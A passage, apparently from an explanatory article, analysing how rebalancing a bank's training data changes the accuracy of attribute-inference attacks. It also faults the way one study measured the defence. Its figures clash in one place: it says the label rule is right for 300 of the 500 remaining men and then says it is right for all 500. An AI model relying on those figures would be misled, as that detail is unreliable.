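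The share of married customers in the training data is 50% before and after the defence, so a successful group-share attack on it still gives the right answer. But the share of men in the training data has fallen from a half to a third. An attacker who infers that share and takes it for the share of men among the bank's customers will be wrong. He can correct the mistake if he knows about the defence and has learned elsewhere that the men's correlation is really 0.6. Lowering it to 0.2 means keeping half the men, so the 500 who remain represent 1,000.

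The bank could prevent this shift by also discarding 500 women at random, but it would then train on only half of its records.

Resampling to a chosen share can hide the share but strengthen the correlation. Lowering the correlation can also change the share of married people. For example, the bank can lower the men's correlation to 0.2 by removing 333 married high earners and no one else. It keeps 667 men instead of 500, but only 25% of them are married. A group-share attacker would then infer the wrong share for the bank's customers. However, someone who guesses that every man in the training data is single would be right 75% of the time, compared with 60% for the label rule if the bank had kept the share at 50%.

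Balancing also doesn't mislead an attacker who knows from everyday experience that married people tend to earn more. In the original data, the label rule is right for 800 of the 1,000 men. Among the 500 men who remain after the balancing in the table, it is right for 300, or 60%. The bank discarded only men who fit the pattern, so the rule is right for all 500 of them.

Kabir and colleagues define the gap in attack accuracy over the records that a model was trained on. If they followed that definition after balancing, their measure of the defence's success leaves out the discarded people, whose marital status is the easiest to guess. Those people are still the bank's customers, and Jayaraman and Evans found that attribute inference works as well on people outside the training data as on those in it.
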